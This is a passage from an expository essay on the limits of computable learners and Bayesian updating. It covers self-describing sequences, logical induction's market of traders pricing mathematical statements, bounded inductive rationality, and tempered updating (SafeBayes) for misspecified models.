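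Putnam also believed that scientists have a method that escapes his argument. They propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that fits the data, so they will eventually adopt any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg replies that this method works because of the hypotheses it is given. No program could supply every computable hypothesis without also supplying some that at some point fail to produce a prediction, and a Bayesian given the same hypotheses from outside would do just as well. Putnam's argument therefore favors people over machines only if the way people invent hypotheses is uncomputable, and it is hard to see how anyone could find that out.

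Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with a weighted mixture of all programs, including those that get stuck. His predictor converges to the right answers on every computable sequence, but it is not computable. A program can calculate better and better approximations to each of its probabilities, but it can never determine how good the current approximation is. The program has to stop somewhere to make a prediction, and any computable rule for stopping makes it an ordinary computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of the underlying machine, so the advice to approximate this ideal rules out no computable predictor. He thinks designers would do better to ask which assumptions their program makes and what data those assumptions suit.

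### Sequences that describe themselves

No program can learn everything, but some programs can learn far more than any learner by enumeration. The standard example comes from Jānis Bārzdiņš and from Lenore and Manuel Blum. Every program has a number, and a sequence is self-describing if it starts with k zeros followed by a 1 and program number k produces the whole sequence.

Such sequences exist because of the recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation that allows a program to use its own number. A program can look up its number k, write k zeros and a 1, then continue with the binary digits of pi or any other computable pattern.

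A very simple predictor learns all the self-describing sequences. It predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, counts the zeros before it, and then runs the program with that number to obtain every later bit. Its only wrong prediction is at the first 1. Legg (2006) similarly observes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that very simple predictors can learn arbitrarily complex sequences, even though no computable predictor can learn them all.

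No computable learner by enumeration can do the same. It learns only the sequences on its list, because on any other sequence it either runs out of candidates or keeps replacing them, making a mistake each time. And no program can produce a list that contains all the self-describing sequences. For any list that a program produces, another program could look up its own number k, write k zeros and a 1, and then make its next bit differ from the bit at the same position in the first sequence on the list, the bit after that differ from the second sequence, and so on. The result is a self-describing sequence that is not on the list.

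The simple predictor avoids this problem because it runs program number k without checking that the program always gives an output. If the sequence is not self-describing, the predictor may run forever without making a prediction. A learner that always answers cannot run unchecked programs in this way, and for any such learner there is a self-describing sequence on which it is wrong about every bit after the opening.

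Each sequence in this example identifies the program that produces it, in a code that the predictor was designed to read, so one might object that the example is a trick. Belot accepts that many results in the field depend on tricks of this sort, but points out that Podnieks's predictor does not. Its proportion of failures approaches zero on every computable sequence, which no program that always answers can match. So being able to give no answer is a real advantage, at least for a learner with unlimited time.

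### What a computable Bayesian can learn

A Bayesian that spreads its credence over a computable list of sequences can learn only a limited class of sequences, much like a learner that works by enumeration. But a prior does not have to come from a list, and Belot proves that for any computable predictor M there is a computable Bayesian that always favors the same bit as M.

After any series of bits, this Bayesian starts with credence 1/2 that the next bit will be 0, and then runs M. If M outputs 0 after k steps, the credence rises by 1/10ᵏ⁺¹, and if M outputs 1, it falls by the same amount. For example, an output of 0 after three steps gives a credence of 0.5001. If M never outputs anything, the credence is exactly 1/2. A program can calculate this credence to any desired precision without determining whether M will ever produce an output, because a late output makes almost no difference.

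These numbers determine a complete prior. For instance, the credence that the sequence starts with 10 is the credence that the first bit is 1 times the credence that the second bit is 0 given that the first is 1. The agent follows Bayes' rule exactly, and it learns every sequence that M learns, meaning that from some point on it always gives the true next bit a credence above 1/2. If M is the simple predictor for self-describing sequences, the agent learns all of those sequences.

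Bayes' rule by itself therefore does not prevent a program from learning to predict anything that another program can learn to predict. But M does all the learning and the prior only records its predictions, so a designer would still have to find M.

### Weak credences and missing knowledge

The first drawback for the Bayesian is that its credences may stay close to 1/2 forever. For any computable prior, a program can look up its own number k, write k zeros and a 1, and from then on choose a bit to which the prior gives a credence of at most 0.51. (It cannot always find one with at most 0.50, because it can only approximate the credences.) The resulting sequence is self-describing. A Bayesian with that prior may come to favor the right bit every time, but its credence in each bit the program chooses this way will never exceed 0.51. The same construction works with any number above 1/2 in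 place of 0.51.

On the Brier score, this Bayesian does almost as badly as an agent that always has credence 1/2. It scores at least 0.48 on each bit after the opening, while that agent scores 0.50. A program that gave credence 1 to each of the simple predictor's answers would score a perfect 0 on every bit except one.

That program does better because it doesn't need credences about sequences on which the simple predictor gets stuck. A Bayesian needs a credence for every possible series of bits, so it has to choose a number before it can know whether the simple predictor will ever give an answer. It is uncertain about what a particular program will output, which is a mathematical fact. This is consistent with the theorem that Bayes' rule maximizes expected accuracy, because that theorem concerns agents that already have a complete prior. Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can become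 confident about every sequence in a class only if some program that always answers can learn the whole class.

The second drawback arises because the agent knows that a program is producing the sequence. It seems that the agent should give this statement credence 1, and it would then have to divide all its credence among individual computable sequences. Suppose also, as Belot does, that the prior does not rule out any finite series of bits. Then every finite series begins some sequence with positive credence, and the Bayesian learns every sequence that has positive credence. So after any series of bits, there is a continuation on which the Bayesian favors one bit over the other. A program that searches for such a continuation and then writes the opposite of the favored bit can always find another and repeat the process. If the program starts by writing its own number, it can produce a self-describing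 sequence on which the Bayesian makes infinitely many mistakes.

A computable Bayesian that learns every self-describing sequence therefore cannot be certain that a program is producing the bits, even though it knows this is true. In the extreme case, the Bayesian that copies M gives credence 0 to every individual sequence, and so to the claim that the sequence is computable. Belot expects many Bayesians to find such priors unsettling. They have to choose between a prior that includes everything the agent knows and one that lets the agent learn as much as other programs can.

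### Naming the right hypothesis

Earlier work reached a harsher conclusion about Bayes' rule. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, describe a problem that some programs can solve, but none that update by Bayes' rule. Some programs do behave like Bayesians on this problem, but only a Bayesian that does not have to be computable can solve it. Juhl (1993), in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry*, similarly found that for every solvable problem of a general type, some prior leads a Bayesian to the solution, but that this is no longer true if the agent has limited computing power.

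These results are compatible with Belot's because the learner has a different task. In problems of identification, it must settle on the right hypothesis, for instance by naming a program that produces the sequence, whereas in Belot's problem it only has to predict the next bit. Identifying a self-describing sequence is easy for a program that isn't Bayesian, since it can count the opening zeros and name program number k. A Bayesian has to divide its credence among hypotheses and calculate how well each one fits the data. To do that here, it would need to know which numbers belong to programs that produce self-describing sequences, and no program can pick those out.

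The Bayesian that copies M succeeds at one task and fails at the other. It predicts self-describing sequences correctly, but it gives each of them a prior of 0. Conditionalizing on bits it considered possible can never raise a credence of 0, so the agent never gives any credence to the sequence it is predicting.

Bayes' rule can also be a handicap because it requires credence 0 in a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, construct a theory that predicts one definite outcome for every observation, although no program can work out all of its predictions. Even so, some program will eventually reject the theory if it is false and never reject it if it is true. This program sometimes needs later observations to detect that earlier ones contradicted the theory. Bayes' rule does not allow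 such a delay, and Kelly and Schulte prove that no computable Bayesian's credence in the theory is guaranteed to approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The example requires observations with infinitely many possible values, so it could not arise with a sequence of bits. Kelly and Schulte leave open whether any theory of real scientific interest behaves in the same way.

### Success with no time limit

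An ideal agent can give up a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it, and be certain of what it knows, without limiting what it can learn. Either practice can prevent a computer program from learning things that it could otherwise learn. The fact that an ideal agent would follow these norms is therefore not enough reason for machines to follow them. The same is true for people if human reasoning is computable, as Belot presumes.

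But the theorems offer little guidance for choosing an updating rule, because they concern only long-run performance. By their standard, a program that guesses at random for the first trillion bits and then switches to a good method has still learned the sequence. The theorems also don't account for how long each prediction takes. A guarantee that it would eventually stop making mistakes doesn't help a medical program that has one minute to interpret a patient's readings.

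Enumeration and confident Bayesian learning also fail only because there is no known limit on how long the unknown program takes to produce each bit. Belot cites a theorem by Blum and Blum that a computable list can cover a class of sequences if and only if, roughly, programs can produce all of them within some computable time limit. Suppose a designer knows that the unknown program needs at most a million times n steps for the nth bit. The learner can then go through all programs and cut off any that take longer. Enumeration then works, and a Bayesian learner's credence in the true sequence can approach 1.

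A designer can probably assume some limit of this kind for most processes a real agent has to predict. The obstacle is then the amount of computation. If the unknown program is 100 bits long, a suitable prior can keep the number of mistakes to little more than 100, but the learner has to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of that length or shorter.

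## A reasoner uncertain about mathematics

An agent may have to estimate what a program would output without having time to run it, or bet on a distant digit of π. Enough calculation would settle either question, but no observation of the outside world would. The probability axioms require the agent to be certain of the answer even if it has not done the calculation.

### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, it follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. An agent that obeys the probability axioms must have at least as much credence in a statement as in anything that implies it, so the agent must be as sure of this digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the statement is false, the agent must have credence 0 in it. The probability axioms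 forbid a credence of 1/10 in both cases, although that seems sensible for someone who has not worked out the digit.

Under this requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience, the agent must be certain of everything that follows from what it is already certain of. The same difficulty arises in logics of knowledge that don't use numbers. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka and describes a solution as the right balance between idealizing agents and allowing for their actual logical abilities.

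Bayes' rule cannot describe an agent that learns by calculating. Suppose E is a true mathematical statement about a digit. The axioms give E credence 1 from the start, so conditioning on E after the calculation leaves the agent's credence in any hypothesis H unchanged: c(H & E) / c(E) = c(H). If the calculation changes the agent's credences, its earlier credences must have violated the axioms.

The Dutch book argument leads to the same standard. An agent with credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. If the digit is a 7, the agent loses 90 cents in every logically possible case. The bookmaker only needs to know a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't.

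### Credences that change by thinking

I. J. Good had pointed out the problem by 1950. He later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes as an agent thinks, without new evidence. Russell and Subramanian mention that he applied his ideas about limited reasoning to chess programs. A program's credence that White can force a win might rise from 0.5 to 0.9 as the program searches further ahead, although the pieces have not moved. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), we cannot expect such estimates to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. The program might give different credences to two descriptions of the same position until it works out that they are equivalent.

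Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed a weaker axiom, under which a person must be certain of a logical truth only once she knows it is one. A Dutch book then counts against her only if she loses in every case she has not ruled out. By this standard, the agent that sold its ticket for 10 cents did nothing wrong, because as far as it knew, the digit might not have been a 7.

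This also allows for gradual progress. A student who wants to know whether a formula with two letters is always true can check the four combinations of true and false one by one. Her credence may rise with each success, and it has to reach 1 only after the fourth.

Credences that change by thinking might also help with a puzzle about scientific evidence. On the standard account, which Eells sets out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence E supports a theory T if c(T | E) is higher than c(T). Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Their credence in the anomaly was already close to 1, so conditionalizing on it could hardly have raised their credence in the new theory, yet physicists counted it as strong evidence. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that a solution to the problem of logical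 omniscience would help with this puzzle. Physicists had newly learned the logical fact that the theory implied the anomaly.

Hacking's standard permits too much. Someone who has not computed a digit may have credence 0.99 that it is a 9, for no reason, without contradicting anything she knows. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such weakened axioms don't settle what an agent's credences should be before it has a proof.

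### A market in mathematical statements

Their own proposal, logical induction, concerns an agent that revises its credences once a day. A separate program, the "deductive process", supplies a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to give good credences to statements long before they appear on the list.

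Garrabrant and colleagues treat each credence as a price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and an agent with credence 0.75 will buy or sell shares at 75 cents. A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day, which sets how many shares to buy or sell depending on all the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

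Some statements will never have a proof or a disproof, so there has to be another way to value shares in them. Consider every assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems listed so far. Garrabrant and colleagues call these assignments worlds, and a trader's holdings have a definite value in each. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all worlds still open on those days,

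- the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed loss, and
- the value has no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10, and every share it buys from then on brings a sure gain of 50 cents. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every open world. The trader doesn't need to know which of the two is true or what they mean.

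### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. The program starts from a list of all efficiently computable traders. To build this list, it pairs every program with every time limit of the permitted form and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Programs that run forever therefore don't prevent it from listing every such trader, although they do prevent computable learners from listing every useful predictor.

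On day n the algorithm runs the first n traders. It makes copies of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because there is no way to know in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. It scales down any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget in some open world. Then it combines all the orders into one pooled trader, with a weight of 2^(−k−b) for the copy of trader k that has a budget of b dollars. If any single trader exploited the market, the pooled trader would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's profits and could lose at most $2 on all the others.

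The last step is to find prices at which the pooled trader gains almost nothing. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of everything the trader would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell. Strategies must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in an order, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pooled trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the pooled trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain never reaches $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

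A simplified example shows how the traders determine a price. Suppose that only the first two traders on the list deal in a certain statement. At a price of p dollars, the first orders 0.6 − p shares and the second 0.1 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together, the first trader's copies have a weight of 1/2 and the second's a weight of 1/4. Their orders cancel when

1/2 × (0.6 − p) + 1/4 × (0.1 − p) = 0,

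which gives a price of about 43 cents. If the first trader's strategy goes on to lose $1, its $1 copy stops trading. That halves the first trader's weight, and the price falls to 35 cents. A strategy that loses money thus loses influence, much as a hypothesis that predicts badly loses credence under Bayes' rule.

### Betting on distant digits of π

Let statement n be "Digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7." The statement is quick to write, but calculating the digit soon becomes hopeless, since by day 100 its position is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow even faster.) Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no quick method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than that.

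If the price of statement n on day n were below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market. It would buy at those prices, never holding more than one unsettled share at a time, and wait for the proofs. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain at least 2 cents per share on average. Its total gains would grow without limit while its losses stayed bounded. A logical inductor can therefore price these statements below 8 cents only finitely often. The same argument works for any threshold below 10 cents, and a similar argument with a trader that sells shares works for any threshold above it. The price of statement n on day n therefore approaches 10 cents. The price of each statement eventually moves to $0 or $1, once the deductive process has settled the digit.

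Hacking's weaker axioms allow a credence of 1/10 but do not require it. Logical induction thus gives a reason for that credence, but the reason applies to a long series of bets, and a single digit would not be enough to establish it.

### What the prices learn

Similar arguments about traders prove theorems about every logical inductor. The price of each statement converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property coherence in the limit. Statements that the axioms leave undecided have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

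Logical inductors learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Coherence in the limit alone would be unimpressive, since a program could get all the theorems right by giving everything credence 0 until a proof turned up. With a logical inductor, if a quick program generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear for a billion years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. The prices also come to reflect logical relationships. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs for the nth input will add up to nearly $1 by day n, long before anyone can run the program.

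A logical inductor is also well calibrated in the long run. Among statements to which it assigns a probability near 80%, about 80% are true, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge if statements come in ever larger groups that are true or false together. Suppose a billion statements all depend on whether one distant digit is even. The right credence for each is one half, yet they will be either all true or all false, so the agent will look badly calibrated either way.

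The theorem on self-trust says, roughly, that a logical inductor's credence in a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a credence above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. This self-trust has to fail for some statements about the agent itself. An example is "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents", whose truth depends on its own price. Logical inductors give the nth such statement a price that approaches 80 cents as n grows, so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. This is possible because traders' strategies are continuous. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would balance their orders.

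### The difference from Bayes' rule

If E is the theorem that arrives on day n + 1, an agent following Bayes' rule would set P_{n+1}(H) equal to P_n(H | E), where P_n is its credence on day n. The logical induction algorithm instead searches for a whole new set of prices, and the old prices matter only through the traders' strategies and what remains of their budgets. Prices can therefore change when another trader joins the market, even on a day with no new theorems. They can also recover from a mistaken 0 or 1, which is impossible under Bayes' rule.

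On any given day the prices may not be coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 the price of "A and B" is 12 cents and the price of B is 1 cent. The usual ratio would give A a probability of 1,200% conditional on B, so they cap the ratio at 1. With this cap, conditioning every day's prices on an extra axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

A familiar feature of Bayes' rule also holds approximately. In the urn game, the two possible posteriors averaged out to the prior. Similarly, for a quickly generated series of statements, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth statement on day n comes close to the probability it expects to assign later.

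The criterion relaxes the Dutch book standard. It counts only traders that work within the time limit, so a bookmaker with a much faster computer could take the agent's money forever. Such a bookmaker could calculate the digits of π, buy 10-cent shares only in those that were 7s, and make 90 cents on each. The criterion also allows an efficient trader to make a sure profit, as long as its total winnings are bounded. This standard seems fair for an agent that had no way to calculate the digits, but it wouldn't protect one that regularly traded against better computers.

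*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, adds that the exact time limit is not crucial to the definition. A designer could instead protect the agent only against traders whose running time grows in proportion to n. The algorithm would still have to do more work than any of these traders, because it runs them all, so it does not show that an agent can protect itself from opponents whose computers are as fast as its own.

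### No guarantee by any given date

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force. If the pooled trader dealt in just 30 statements and prices were in whole cents, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible price lists. Checking one list could require calculating profits for about a billion combinations of true and false.

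Its protection against exploitation can also be extremely weak for a long time. The pooled trader gains less than $1 in total, and all but one of its copies together lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 40 with a budget of $1, that limit is about $6.6 trillion.

No logical inductor can guarantee much more about when its prices will become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, such as setting every price to zero on day 23, leaves it a logical inductor. The criterion therefore permits a credence of 0.99 that some digit is a 9 on the day the agent has to bet on it. Also, no program can calculate, for every statement and every level below $1, a date after which the statement's price will stay above that level if the statement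 is a theorem. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

Some general laws also remain uncertain forever. A logical inductor for arithmetic becomes confident that the axioms yield no contradiction within a million steps, or within any other number of steps that a program can specify, but it never becomes certain that they yield no contradiction at all. No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general law whose instances are all true, so this uncertainty is not simply a defect of the algorithm.

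The theory gives an agent little help in deciding how long to think. A logical inductor cannot concentrate on the one statement that a decision depends on, and *ARCHES* notes that the theory does not estimate how much computation a given task will need.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes a different approach that would give a guarantee at a particular time. It describes a predictor that can only approximate the exact probability of an answer given its data. If we know the approximation is very likely to be within 0.02 of the exact value, then an output of 0.75 means the exact value is very likely between 0.73 and 0.77. The data determine the exact value, so the predictor is uncertain about it only because its computation is limited. Such a guarantee is more useful to someone who needs an answer today, but it requires a known limit on the error. Ensuring such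 a limit is computationally hard in general, even in Bayesian networks.

### Choosing without knowing the answer

A logical inductor has credences but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that faces a series of choices and sees only the reward for the option it picks. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Most people would take the 0.6, but the only advice standard decision theory offers is to calculate the digit and choose it if it is 1.

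In this theory, the agent makes a choice in each round and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
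- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent chooses in round t between being paid the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a sure payment x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. This promise is always met, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so it cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true for 0.499 and any other promise below 1/2. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore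 be at least x or 1/2, whichever is higher. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The theory also gives an answer where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose that option A pays 1/2, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew in advance which option it would choose would prefer the other one. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A, because the hypothesis that recommends A and estimates its payoff at 1/2 is always accurate, while choosing B always pays 0.

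Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet their conditions. These agents learn to earn at least as much as any guaranteed payoff they are offered, which protects them from Dutch books in the long run. When two of them play a game repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. They can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although each aims only at the current round's reward and would earn more in that round by betraying the other.

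Like those for logical induction, these results concern the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent must eventually treat unpredictable binary digits of π as even bets, but it may bet at any odds on the first one it meets. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

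## A learner whose hypotheses are all false

Hellman and Cover's learner correctly assumed that its coin was one of two. Few agents outside such games can rely on such an assumption. A weather program can represent only the patterns that its equations express, and the atmosphere may follow none of them. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses a model, and they call the model misspecified if it does not contain the truth. Limited agents are more likely than ideal ones to have a misspecified model, because every hypothesis takes memory to store and time to check.

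The main arguments for Bayes' rule give little reason to trust it when all of an agent's hypotheses are false. The accuracy theorem, for example, concerns the accuracy an agent expects under its own prior, and this agent's prior gives the truth a credence of 0.

### The nearest false hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.8 or that it is 0.2. The usual measure of how far a hypothesis q is from the truth p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

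D(p, q) = sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x)).

It is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.105 for the first hypothesis and 0.382 for the second. On average, each flip adds the difference, 0.277, to the log odds in favor of 0.8. The odds therefore grow without limit, and the agent's credence in 0.8 approaches 1 even though the hypothesis is false.

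Under standard conditions the same thing happens in larger models, and the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. But the nearest hypothesis may not be a good one. An agent that is certain of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.56 on the next flip. If it had kept its initial credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, it would give heads a probability of 1/2 and score 0.50. Learning has made its predictions worse, because an even blend of the two hypotheses is closer to the truth than either one.

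The agent can also become very confident for no good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider the same two hypotheses when the coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the agent favors 0.8 by more than a million to one. More than a third of 100-flip series with a fair coin produce a lead at least that large for one hypothesis or the other.

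### A regression that goes wrong

The published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), describes a more surprising failure, in which the model contains a very good hypothesis but the Bayesian does not settle on it. The task is regression, predicting one quantity, y, from another, x, by fitting a curve to past examples.

For each example, the computer tossed a fair coin. On heads, it picked x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus random noise. On tails, it set both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y was therefore zero at every x. The learner considered polynomial curves of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 50. Each hypothesis combined a curve with a noise level that was the same at every x. Every hypothesis was false, because about half the points had no noise. But the flat line at zero was among the hypotheses, had a substantial prior, and was the closest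 to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

After 100 examples, the average curve under the Bayesian posterior still overfit, with large wiggles that followed the noise. The Bayesian did very well when it learned only from the noisy half of the data, even though the noiseless points in the other half lie exactly on the right line.

In their main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen used 50 possible inputs, only four of which affected y, and again made half the points noiseless. They averaged the results over 30 runs. Until it had seen about 100 examples, the Bayesian's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It also underestimated its error and favored hypotheses with too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but it needed much more data to do so when there were 100 possible inputs. When the assumption about noise was true, the Bayesian did very well, and the extra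 inputs made almost no difference.

The Bayesian fails because it predicts with a blend of many curves. In the polynomial version, the blend's predictions are fairly precise at x = 0, where half the data lie, and much more uncertain elsewhere. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis in the model can represent. The blend therefore gives the observed values a higher probability than the flat line does, even though most of the curves in it are bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, by about 90 examples, the blend's advantage was so large that the learner's own model gave an advantage of that size a probability below one in ten trillion. This is overwhelming evidence that the model or the prior is wrong, but Bayes' rule can only move credence among the hypotheses already in the model.

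Whether this matters depends on the task. If the agent has to assign high probabilities to what happens, as in data compression, the blend does well, so standard updating is fine. The blend does badly if the agent has to predict y with a small squared error or report how large its errors will be.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data "evilly", and their experiments don't prove that the failure would last forever with unlimited inputs. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved this for a more artificial classification problem. Several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing a curve's complexity also had severe problems with these data. Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in real measurements of daily temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London.

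### Giving the evidence less weight

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

new credence in H ∝ old credence in H × (likelihood of the evidence under H)^η,

where "∝" means that the agent then rescales its credences to add up to 1. This is called tempered updating. Bayes' rule is the case η = 1, and with η = 0 the agent never learns anything. In the urn game, the likelihoods of a black ball are 3/4 and 3/8. With η = 0.5 the agent uses their square roots, 0.866 and 0.612, so its credence in urn A rises from 0.5 to 0.586 instead of 0.667.

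| η | Credence in urn A after a black ball | Credence in urn A after a white ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.387 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.138 |

In the urn game, tempering is a mistake because one of the agent's two hypotheses is true. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.429 to 0.445, and a bookmaker could exploit its plan to underreact. With the fair coin, tempering helps. An agent that uses η = 0.5 treats every two flips as one, so after 55 heads and 45 tails its odds are about a thousand to one instead of a million to one. But tempering would not help the agent whose coin lands heads 60% of the time, because with any η above 0 it still ends up certain of 0.8. Tempering helps an agent find the best single hypothesis in its model, but it does not help if that hypothesis is unsuitable for the task.

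In the regression, the best single hypothesis is excellent. Grünwald and van Ommen show that if η is small enough, tempered updating gives exactly the same credences as Bayes' rule would in a different model that contains the truth, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning apply. A smaller η also slows learning, so the agent should not lower it more than necessary.

The right η depends on the unknown truth. An obvious approach is to choose the value under which the agent's past predictions gave the data the highest probability, but this fails here because it rewards hypercompression and picks a value near 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes method changes the way of scoring those predictions:

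- Choose a list of values to try. In the main experiment, these were 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
- For each value, go through the examples in order. Before each one, calculate the tempered posterior from the earlier examples.
- Score every hypothesis separately on the new example, with a penalty of −log of the probability (or probability density) that it gave to the outcome. Average these penalties, weighting each by the credence in that hypothesis.
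- Add up the averages over all examples and keep the η with the lowest total.

The standard score instead averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two hypotheses, which give heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the coin lands heads. The average probability of heads is 0.5, so the standard penalty is 0.69. The hypotheses' separate penalties are 0.22 and 1.61, and SafeBayes uses their average, 0.92. It penalizes an agent whose hypotheses disagree, even if their errors cancel out, so the total is low only if most of the credence is on hypotheses that predict well by themselves.

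On the 100 polynomial examples, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the noise assumption was true and far better when the assumption was false.

The method takes more computation, since trying 25 values of η on 100 examples requires 2,500 posteriors. In a supplement to the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen add that the η it chooses can depend on the order of the examples even when the order means nothing, and that the proofs of its reliability hold only under restrictive conditions. η is also one more number that someone or something has to set, like the adjustable bonus that some rules give to hypotheses that explain the evidence well.

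### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Tempering keeps the false likelihood and gives it less weight. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, allow the agent to do without a likelihood. Often an agent only wants to know one quantity, such as a median, and modeling everything else about the data is extra work and an extra source of error. They replace the likelihood with a loss function ℓ(θ, x), which measures how badly a value θ of that quantity fits an observation x:

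new credence in θ ∝ old credence in θ × exp(−w × ℓ(θ, x)).

The number w sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, w has the same role as η, and setting w to 1 gives Bayes' rule.

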